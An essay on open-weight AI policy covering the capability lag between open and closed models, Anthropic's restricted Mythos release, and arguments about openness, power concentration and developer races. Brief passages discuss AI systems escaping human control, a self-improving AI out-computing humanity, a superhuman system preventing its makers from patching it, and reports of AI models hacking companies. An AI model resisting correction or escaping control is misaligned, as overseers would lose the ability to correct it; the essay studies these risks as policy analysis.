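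Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that controls on dangerous models would become less effective over time (Toner, 2025). She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep such models away from terrorists indefinitely. Toner objected that this policy has to restrict a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid. The best model costs more to train every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level falls quickly. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years, so the controls would have to reach more and more people.

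Toner also thought that opponents of such controls ended their argument too soon, because showing that controls will fail does not prevent the attacks. She proposed treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Against hacking, she suggested helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security and getting new defensive tools into wide use before attackers have equally capable models. For biology, her suggestions included screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing broad treatments such as a universal flu vaccine. She is not an expert in either field and offered these only as illustrations.

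Toner's buffer begins earlier than OpenAI's delay did, when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, just as withholding a model does. In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

She acknowledged that the approach could fail if AI advanced so fast that several threats arrived together, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limited her argument to misuse by people. She was much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

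### How long the buffer lasts

The lag is usually measured as the number of months between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. The result depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one general score, its Capabilities Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a non-profit evaluator, on the longest task that a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours it would take a skilled human. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Epoch also has a separate hacking index, which it reports in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

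| Ability measured | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, 70 short exercises | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, long attack on a simulated network | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking, combined index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Mozilla also estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

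Part of the spread comes from the type of task. Both of AISI's figures in the table describe the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short exercises, it did about as well as the best closed models from February. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. A long attack tests planning and persistence as well as hacking skill. AISI gave the network result less weight because it had few simulated networks to test on.

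The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the questions, so public tests may overstate the abilities of models that are behind.

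All these estimates also measure past gaps. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind the first closed model to match it on a general index. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. Defenders need to know how long an open-weight model would take to reach 60, and nobody could yet say. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That is consistent with AISI's four-month estimate, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April. AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will make similar jumps.

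The trend is unclear. AISI's 2025 tests put the hacking lag at six to ten months, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. But Epoch's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. For hacking, six months is a reasonable estimate, though it could easily be off by a couple of months.

### Early access to Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview was one of the models behind the April jump. Anthropic announced it on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to the company, Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use to help them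 repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. They used Mythos as a service and never held its weights, which some people think defenders need. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Journalists soon compared Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. The most detailed comparison, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, credited Anthropic with much stronger evidence. OpenAI had feared misuse that nobody had yet seen, whereas Anthropic could point to thousands of real flaws, including one that had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox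 browser, Anthropic's next-best model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. A staged release that tried out the weaker model first would have led people to badly underestimate the stronger one.

The partners' work was different too. OpenAI's partners studied a threat, while Anthropic's could remove part of it by fixing their own software.

Some experts doubted that Mythos was so unusual. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that a large fraction of his colleagues saw it as more of the same. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that it was better at finding flaws than other models. This objection concerns marginal risk, but it also bears on timing. If attackers could already do much the same with other models, the buffer was shorter than Anthropic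 thought, or had never existed.

The partners used the time to look for flaws in their software, and by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Patching was slower for open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and reports arrived faster than maintainers could handle them, so some asked Anthropic to slow down.

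Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. A post on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. By 2 November, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) showed 5,087 reported and 629 patched. The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number unpatched had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

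In June, Schneier commented on Anthropic's May update. He thought it odd that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had written in the update that maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it expected many more patches soon. More patches followed, but even if every patch counted in November had fixed a flaw reported by May, about 60% of those early reports would still have been open. The true position is somewhat better than these numbers suggest, because Anthropic sent many reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and it has probably missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

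Meanwhile, the time left to prepare was running out. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had reported 83.1% for Mythos four months earlier. On Epoch's broader hacking index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models, so it had probably not matched Mythos in every area of hacking. Z.ai limited early access to selected security partners, which shows that a developer of open-weight models can give defenders a head start too.

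### A patch and a vaccine

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one after six months, and defenders learn of the danger on the day the closed model appears. If a software company needs two months to write, test and deliver a fix, it finishes four months before the open-weight model appears, and attackers who were waiting for that model find the flaw already fixed. If the danger is instead an engineered virus and a vaccine takes five years, the vaccine arrives four and a half years after the open-weight model.

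The delay still cuts the period of exposure to the virus from 60 months to 54, whereas for the software flaw it removes only the two months that the fix would have taken. But it helps against the virus only by postponing the danger, and the vaccine isn't ready when the danger arrives. To finish in time, the vaccine's developers would have to start at least four and a half years before the closed model appeared, which is why Toner put so much weight on forecasting.

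The software half of the example is also too simple, because flaws wait in a backlog to be fixed. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 100 of the flaws on Anthropic's list each month. At that pace they would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if nobody reported any more. Anthropic had conceded in April that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months.

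A published fix protects only the people who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. The time between publishing a fix and installing it can therefore be the most dangerous part of the preparation, and a good open-weight model increases the danger.

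The argument holds best for software that a single well-staffed company writes and updates, such as a browser or an online service. It is weaker for code that volunteers maintain and for machines whose owners seldom install updates. No single repair would solve the problem of misleading text, the worry about GPT-2, so a delay mostly gives people time to learn about the problem. In biology, a lag of about six months might be enough to tighten DNA screening or add to a stockpile of masks, if governments began at once. It is too short for a defence that takes years to develop, unless that work is already under way when the closed model appears.

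## Openness as protection against concentrated power

The arguments about replication and delay treat the spread of a model mainly as a danger, but OpenAI's founders were more afraid of a model that did not spread. In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and he wanted the technology to belong to the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

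### The case Musk and Altman made in 2015

Musk and Altman explained their thinking to Steven Levy that December, in an interview that Slate Star Codex quoted at length. Musk thought having many AIs was probably better than having a few, especially if each could act as an extension of one person's will. Altman contrasted AI that everyone could use freely with a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said everyone would be able to use it, instead of "just Google".

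Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Musk said the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more worried about Dr. Evil getting the only powerful AI, with nothing to counteract it.

Their case has four premises:

- Sole control of very advanced AI would give its holder dangerous power over everyone else.
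- If AI is widely available, nobody has sole control of it.
- Most people mean well, and with AI of their own they can contain the few who do not.
- AI systems do what their users want.

Musk and Altman took the last of these for granted. The premise about containing bad actors also requires "widely available" to mean that people get something close to the best AI there is, because a million well-meaning people with weak systems may be unable to stop one person with a far stronger one.

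MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's launch announcement as saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version that Scott Alexander quoted a few days later ends at "as possible", omitting the founders' safety condition.

### Alexander on monopoly and control

Alexander considered the ways one company's control of AI might turn out badly and found none frightening enough to justify the risks of openness. People had once feared that Microsoft would use Windows to take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. He thought it strange to blame software for a future gap between rich and poor, since it costs almost nothing to copy. He also argued that the government could break up or regulate a company that became too powerful.

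The remaining worry was that AI would make a company stronger than the government. Alexander assumed that a government would act once a rival had perhaps a quarter of its power, so the company would have to overtake it before anyone could respond, which would require a hard takeoff. But a hard takeoff would leave little time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controlled it, so he argued that giving everyone a copy would achieve nothing. And if the systems somehow stayed obedient, Dr. Evil would be a real threat, and OpenAI should not give him its research.

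On this reasoning, openness is unnecessary if AI advances slowly, and useless or dangerous if it advances fast. The argument is weakest in the slow case, where Alexander trusted governments to use their power over AI companies well. A government might instead take the AI for itself. His main reassurance was that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons. That is a single case, and the monopoly lasted only four years.

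He also argued that no one could count on being able to use such a system. He complained that Levy, Musk and Altman had discussed who would "use" a superhuman AI as if it were a microwave. Computers do what their programmers tell them, which often differs from what the programmers meant. When Google Maps directs a driver over a cliff, Google patches the program, but a system more capable than its makers might prevent them from patching it.

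Alexander illustrated this with a story about atomic weapons. In the 1920s, a worried elite invents a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, and posts the instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise it. The bomb blows up a hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. The plan can fail without anyone being evil, so a majority of good people offers no protection. Alexander accepted, however, that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow and the systems were easy to control.

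### Hibbard's case for oversight

Alexander thought slow progress would probably produce many AIs of roughly equal power. Hibbard instead expected a few large ones, because only a few institutions had the computing resources that the first human-level systems would need, and those systems' intelligence would earn money that could buy more intelligence. He feared above all that the owners would use them to manipulate people by working persuasion into ordinary conversation and creating subtle peer pressure. He saw this as a natural next step for many internet companies, which already made their money from clients who wanted to persuade the public.

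Alexander had said that governments could simply regulate such abuses. Hibbard replied that AI is so complex that companies could easily capture their regulators unless the public knew what the systems were for. He also asked how anyone could know that "Dr. Good", Alexander's name for a careful developer, really was good.

Hibbard therefore defended openness as a way for the public to watch powerful institutions, not as a way to disperse power, which he expected to stay with a few of them. His example was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to conceal that its emissions software did not do what the company said. This argument is more modest than Altman's and easier to defend, but it supports a different kind of openness from releasing weights. Someone who downloads a chatbot's weights still cannot see what political messages the developer adds to the version it runs for the public.

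### The argument returns

Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that regulation could create an AI monopoly, whereas Alexander had relied on regulation to check one. Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had also written about OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 in 2019. His 2023 piece responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences for their developers. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

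Howard argued that because these models are general-purpose tools, like a computer or a pen, nobody can guarantee that a model will never help someone do harm. A developer that has to give such a guarantee can only keep the model to itself and sell a restricted service. People inside the company still have the unrestricted model, and they can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build a better one, which their customers cannot do. If AI becomes very powerful, these insiders gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. A licensing board would decide who could join them, and Howard thought the board might become the most powerful group in the world.

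Musk and Altman had contrasted people who have AI with people who do not. Howard contrasted having a model with having access to a service, the choice at issue in the debate over weights. On misuse, he largely repeated Altman, writing that most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use powerful AI to create and protect.

Howard's argument about concentrated power is hard to reconcile with his claim that controls on models cannot work because weights are easy to copy and people will steal them. If stolen copies spread widely, a few companies will not keep the technology to themselves. Howard answered that the copies would go to people with enough money or too few scruples, while law-abiding people would have to make do with the restricted service. He may well be right, but that is a different danger from a monopoly.

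Later that year, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including Yann LeCun of Meta, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped to replicate GPT-2. Only one sentence of the statement deals with power. It warns that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power, which hurts competition and innovation. The statement gave Howard's worry a much broader group of supporters but added little new argument. The signatories acknowledged that open models carry risks and that they did not all agree on how developers should release them.

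Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the argument in a letter in July 2024, the month the company released Llama 3.1. He wrote that open source was necessary to keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies. Fortune (2025) noted this a year later, when he had begun to stress the risks of open-sourcing. The main difference from the earlier statements was that the letter came from one of the few companies that could afford to train such a model, and Meta was offering to give the model away.

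By July 2026 the emphasis had moved from domination to markets. The signatories of the letter that Nvidia published expected open weights to create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application makers as well as model developers, which would keep AI's gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". They also warned that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

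Even without a malicious owner, a breach or breakdown at one company can affect many hospitals and banks at once if they all depend on its model. But thousands of organisations may also run copies of a popular open-weight model that share the same flaw. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that developers cannot make people who have downloaded a model install a corrected version. Open weights therefore protect customers better against a company's failure than against a flaw in the model.

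### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg restated the 2015 case most fully on 10 August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is now. He applied the same reasoning to hacking and business, and concluded that safety depends on many AI systems with different aims checking one another. On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself, even for responsible reasons.

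Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would follow with a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer.

Unlike Altman, Zuckerberg addressed the question of control. He argued that people will not trust AI agents with their affairs unless the agents serve them faithfully, so by the time billions of people rely on agents, developers must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. This does not follow, because billions of people might happily use an agent that manages their email and shopping while nobody knew how a far more capable successor would behave. Alexander had made a similar point in 2015, when he doubted that tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow could show that it would stay safe after it became superhuman.

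There was also evidence against taking control of AI for granted. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that AI models, one of them Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, asked them why Meta thought anyone could control something exponentially smarter.

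Zuckerberg conceded that wide distribution might fail if an AI system learned to improve itself. Such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same hardware. With 1% of the world's computing power, it would then produce slightly more intelligence than the other 99% combined. He proposed that Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies build a lot of computing capacity, give self-improving systems enough of it to stay competitive, and devote the "significant majority" to people's own goals.

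By his own figure, having a majority of the computing power would not be enough. If self-improving systems had 10% of it and used it 100 times as efficiently, they would outweigh everyone else by about eleven to one (0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.9). Everyone else would need the same improvements almost at once. The plan also relies on a few very large companies to restrain themselves, a reliance OpenAI's founders had wanted to avoid.

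### Dependence on a provider or a government

A newer form of the argument concerns customers who could lose access to a model overnight, as Anthropic's did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. On 12 June 2026, the US government sent the company a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an American official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department and cited national security. DW reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone.

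Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* dates the end of the suspension to 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

European governments objected quickly. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, Euronews, 2026). The Commission saw the order as another sign that Europe needed more control over its technology. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, went further and argued that the long-discussed "kill switch" over foreign technology had become real.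 It cited a case from October 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for AI sovereignty, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

Some commentators doubted that Europe was the target. The law professor Théodore Christakis, writing for the privacy association IAPP, argued that the order concerned ways of getting round the models' safeguards and should not be read as a deliberate kill switch against an ally (Christakis). Fortune (2026) suggested that it might have had more to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic than with foreign users. Either explanation may be correct, but customers lost the models whatever the motive. The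 episode also complicates Alexander's reassurance that governments can check AI companies, because the US government cut off users abroad by using its power over Anthropic.

A company can also restrict access on its own initiative. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that an institution that controls access to the most advanced technology can begin to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder. He granted that many leaders of the main AI laboratories are thoughtful, but said that good intentions are no substitute for a system of government.

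Open weights offer protection here because an organisation that was running a downloaded model on its own machines in June could have kept using it. This version of the argument is also easier to defend than the original, because it does not assume that good users can contain bad ones and requires only that a government or company have one working copy that nobody else can switch off.

Open weights protect a customer's access to the model it already has, but not to the next one. In 2026, open-weight models were several months behind the best closed ones, so a customer who relied on them had secure access to a weaker model. If the developer stopped publishing weights, the gap would grow. A European user of Chinese weights does not need the Chinese government's permission to keep running them, but still depends on Chinese companies for a better version.

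Countries also depend on hardware. The European Union was already working on a sovereignty package that aimed to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, DigiconAsia reported. A separate proposal, the Chips Act 2.0, sought €120 billion of investment by 2035. These plans are evidence that downloading a model is not enough to make a country independent.

### Weights without computing power

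The same problem affects Altman's claim that wide availability prevents sole control. The weights of Kimi K3 alone would fill nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Two companies with the same model can also have very different amounts of power. If one can afford ten machines and the other ten thousand, the second can do a thousand times as much with it.

Open-source software became a counterweight to large companies partly because a programmer with an ordinary computer could change it and build something new, but training an AI model requires specialised and expensive resources, most of which belong to a few large technology companies. *Open (for Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and Myers West, 2023) found that companies often use "open" more as marketing or an aspiration than as a technical description. A later version, published in *Nature* in 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually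 closed, and why this matters*, said that claims about open AI often overlook the concentration of these resources.

Howard had hoped to avoid the problem by having people train models together over the internet on the graphics chips in their gaming computers. He pointed out that gamers owned more computing power than AI developers used. But the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

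Seger and colleagues distinguished several meanings of the claim that openness "democratises" AI. Openness helps most with development, because outsiders can study and adapt a released model. It also helps more people use AI, although most of them need a convenient interface too. It spreads profits, since the developer gives up charging for access and faces new competitors. But in 2023 the computing for a new model already cost $10–100 million, and forecasts ran to $1–10 billion. Outsiders could adapt what large companies released but had little say in what those companies built next.

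Openness can even strengthen the company that releases a model. Outside developers build tools for the model and improve it, and the company can use their best ideas in its own products. It can also hire people who already know its technology. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future had a similar worry about Zuckerberg's essay. He agreed that open-source AI was important, but told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used systems Meta designed, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

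Despite these objections, open weights can still weaken a monopoly. Few people need to run a large model themselves if many companies will run it for them. Suppose a job costs $2 in computing, and the only company with a suitable model charges $10. If a comparable model's weights become public, any cloud company with the hardware can offer the job for $3 without spending a billion dollars on training. The original company must then cut its price, offer something better or lose the customer.

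Something like this was happening by 2026, when American businesses were moving to cheaper Chinese models. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, accepted that users of open-weight models pay only for the computing needed to run them. Hosting also makes it harder to exclude customers, because they can take the same model to another provider.

Open weights can end a company's monopoly on selling a published model's capabilities, but they do much less to limit control over building new models. This limited protection may be enough if AI improves gradually and older models remain useful. It is worth less if a short lead is decisive, and Zuckerberg called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". The protection also depends on a continuing supply of new weights, which a few companies can decide to stop. In August 2026, two years after Zuckerberg had called open releases necessary, Meta was promising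 to resume them.

### A state that publishes nothing

Amodei agreed with Altman's first premise, that control of very advanced AI could give someone dangerous power, but he differed on whom to fear. In July 2026, his primary concern was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression on its own people. He considered the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat, though not the only one.

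Amodei said that whether a model's weights are open is irrelevant to this danger. The most dangerous model might be one that Chinese developers train in secret and give only to the army and the security ministry. Nobody else could download it, and American releases would not oblige China to publish it. The founders' argument holds only if the strongest AI is among the systems that people share.

Someone who favours openness could reply that the world would be better able to resist such a state if capable open models were widespread. That depends on how far ahead the state is. If its lead were only a few months, widely available AI might help other countries keep up their defences. But Altman worried about a single AI so far ahead that nothing could counteract it, and many weaker models would not help much against that.

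Amodei wanted to hold back a hostile state mainly through his proposed limits on chip sales. He opposed industrial-scale distillation because he thought it could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on distillation because he thought people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. But he too supported export controls on chips, which he believed had slowed foreign laboratories. Both men therefore treated limiting access to computing power as a better way to hold back a hostile state than open weights.

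Chip controls of this kind do not reduce the concentration of power within the United States. If they succeed, American companies will own the strongest models, and those companies can also train a model in secret and keep it. Zuckerberg regarded that as the most dangerous course. Amodei's reply on open weights offers little protection against it beyond mandatory safety testing, which would check what a model can do but not who controls it. The US government could at least order a company under its jurisdiction to disclose a model or give others access, but it has no such power over a foreign army.

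## Openness and the race between developers

A developer that publishes its work cannot choose who builds on it, so the least careful developer can start from the most careful one's results. This was the main argument against openness among people who worried early about very advanced AI. It applies even if no developer is malicious, as long as one is in a hurry.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Replying on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander thought that two other characters, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, mattered more than the Dr. Evil whom Musk, Altman and Levy had argued about. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test a system until confident in it. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the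 danger and join Dr. Good, making the race unfair in Dr. Good's favor.

Openness removes a careful developer's lead over less careful ones. Suppose Dr. Good's team works out how to build a superhuman AI and publishes its findings, but waits to build the AI until the safety work is done. Dr. Amoral downloads the findings, runs them on a large computer and builds the AI first.

Alexander made this argument conditional on a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem. The control problem is how to make a very capable AI do what its makers intend. If control is easy, Dr. Amoral's untested system will probably behave well anyway. If progress is slow, people can adjust many roughly equal systems until the systems cooperate.

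He took a hard takeoff seriously partly because evolution went from cows to hominids with spears in about twenty million years, but from there to humans with nuclear weapons in only tens of thousands. AI researchers might likewise need only a few basic principles, and could then reach human intelligence and beyond by simulating more neurons. If that guess is right, publication looks especially dangerous, because Dr. Amoral would need hardware but little talent to use somebody else's principles.

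### The leader's margin

In his 2016 paper, Bostrom replaced the two doctors with a more general analysis of how far ahead the leading developer is. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front and the leader will have less time before others catch up.

Bostrom supposed that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work, which can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A leader twelve months ahead of a rival that skips this work can do all of it and still finish six months before the rival. If openness cuts the lead to two months, the same work puts the leader four months behind. If openness cut the lead only to seven months, the leader would still finish first, so the harm depends on whether the lead falls below the time that safety work takes. It also depends on the rival skipping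 the work. If both developers did it, a leader with a two-month lead would still finish two months ahead.

Some safety measures reduce an AI's performance instead of delaying its development. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept that until somebody found a method that slowed the AI less, but one with a small lead might be overtaken.

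Openness also adds competitors. If each rival has an independent 20% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 36% with two rivals and 83% with eight. Larger groups also find it harder to agree to slow down.

Bostrom also considered arguments for openness. Tests of a system's abilities give clearer feedback than tests of its safety, so a developer can more easily fool itself about safety. Outside critics may therefore improve safety work more than they speed up other work. They may also have less to gain from making the system more powerful. The effect could be reversed for an unusually conscientious group, because careless outsiders might dilute its work, but Bostrom warned that most groups will consider themselves unusually conscientious. Developers also have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits even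 when someone else wins the race.

He gave the most weight to the loss of the option to slow down, but thought that timing might reduce the problem. Information published long before the dangerous stage will probably have spread by the time it matters, so a developer could publish openly at first and stop later. But rivals know that it can stop, so its early openness does not guarantee that it will share the most valuable results.

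### OpenAI's private reasons

OpenAI's founders had already discussed such a plan in private. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He agreed that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware.

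Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he considered sharing everything the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* after Musk sued the company for abandoning its original mission.

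Other emails in the same collection show that the founders considered limiting openness before the company launched. In June 2015, Altman proposed an ongoing discussion about what to open-source and what to keep back. In November, he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Alexander, who knew nothing of this, wrote in December that he hoped OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

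The founders partly disclosed the reservation. In March 2016, Brockman drafted and Musk approved an answer to a Wired fact-checker saying that OpenAI might in future delay sharing a potentially dangerous technology. Still, readers of Altman's interview with Levy would have expected more openness than Sutskever allowed for in his email.

By 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, had made a more commercial version of the argument. He told Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google and that its open research might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a far larger scale. In this version, openness benefits the richest developer, whether or not it is careless. OpenAI's Charter, drafted that spring, offered a different remedy for a dangerous race. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial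 general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In March 2023, just after OpenAI had released GPT-4 without explaining how it built the model, Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research openly. He thought open-sourcing made no sense if AI was going to become extremely powerful. This went further than his email, in which he had called early openness the right strategy. He also said that competition was, for the moment, a stronger reason for secrecy than safety.

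Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in April 2026. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jurors that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that the company would open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Savitt also questioned Musk about his "Yup" and asked whether Musk's company xAI had open-sourced its advanced Grok models. "No, but it will," Musk answered, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the verdict did not settle what the founders had promised about openness.

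The case did produce new evidence about OpenAI's later motives. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed the board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability AI or someone else did. Altman wrote that such a release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding (exhibit quoted in Willison 2026).

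In private messages from the same year, which Heath (2026) published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source plans did not go far enough to "really hurt" Stability. Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive, thought openness could help the company set standards and keep its lead, but she did not want to rush out a model just because Stability was about to release one. OpenAI released no open-weight language model until gpt-oss, three years later.

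The 2022 plan reverses the usual race argument. Alexander and Bostrom assumed that a leader who publishes helps its rivals catch up. Altman expected the release of an older, weaker model to protect the leader by taking away the market a newcomer would need. Both can be true, because publishing the research behind the best system helps others build their own, while giving away an older model mainly hurts anyone trying to sell something similar.

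### Countries as competitors

Alexander's Dr. Amoral could have worked in any country, but since 2023 people have more often described the race as one between the United States and China. Musk had raised a similar concern in July 2017, when he sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, in an email that OpenAI (2024) included in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk called this a possible reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project later. They were discussing the company's structure more than its publications, but a secretive government project would have been far from what OpenAI promised in 2015.

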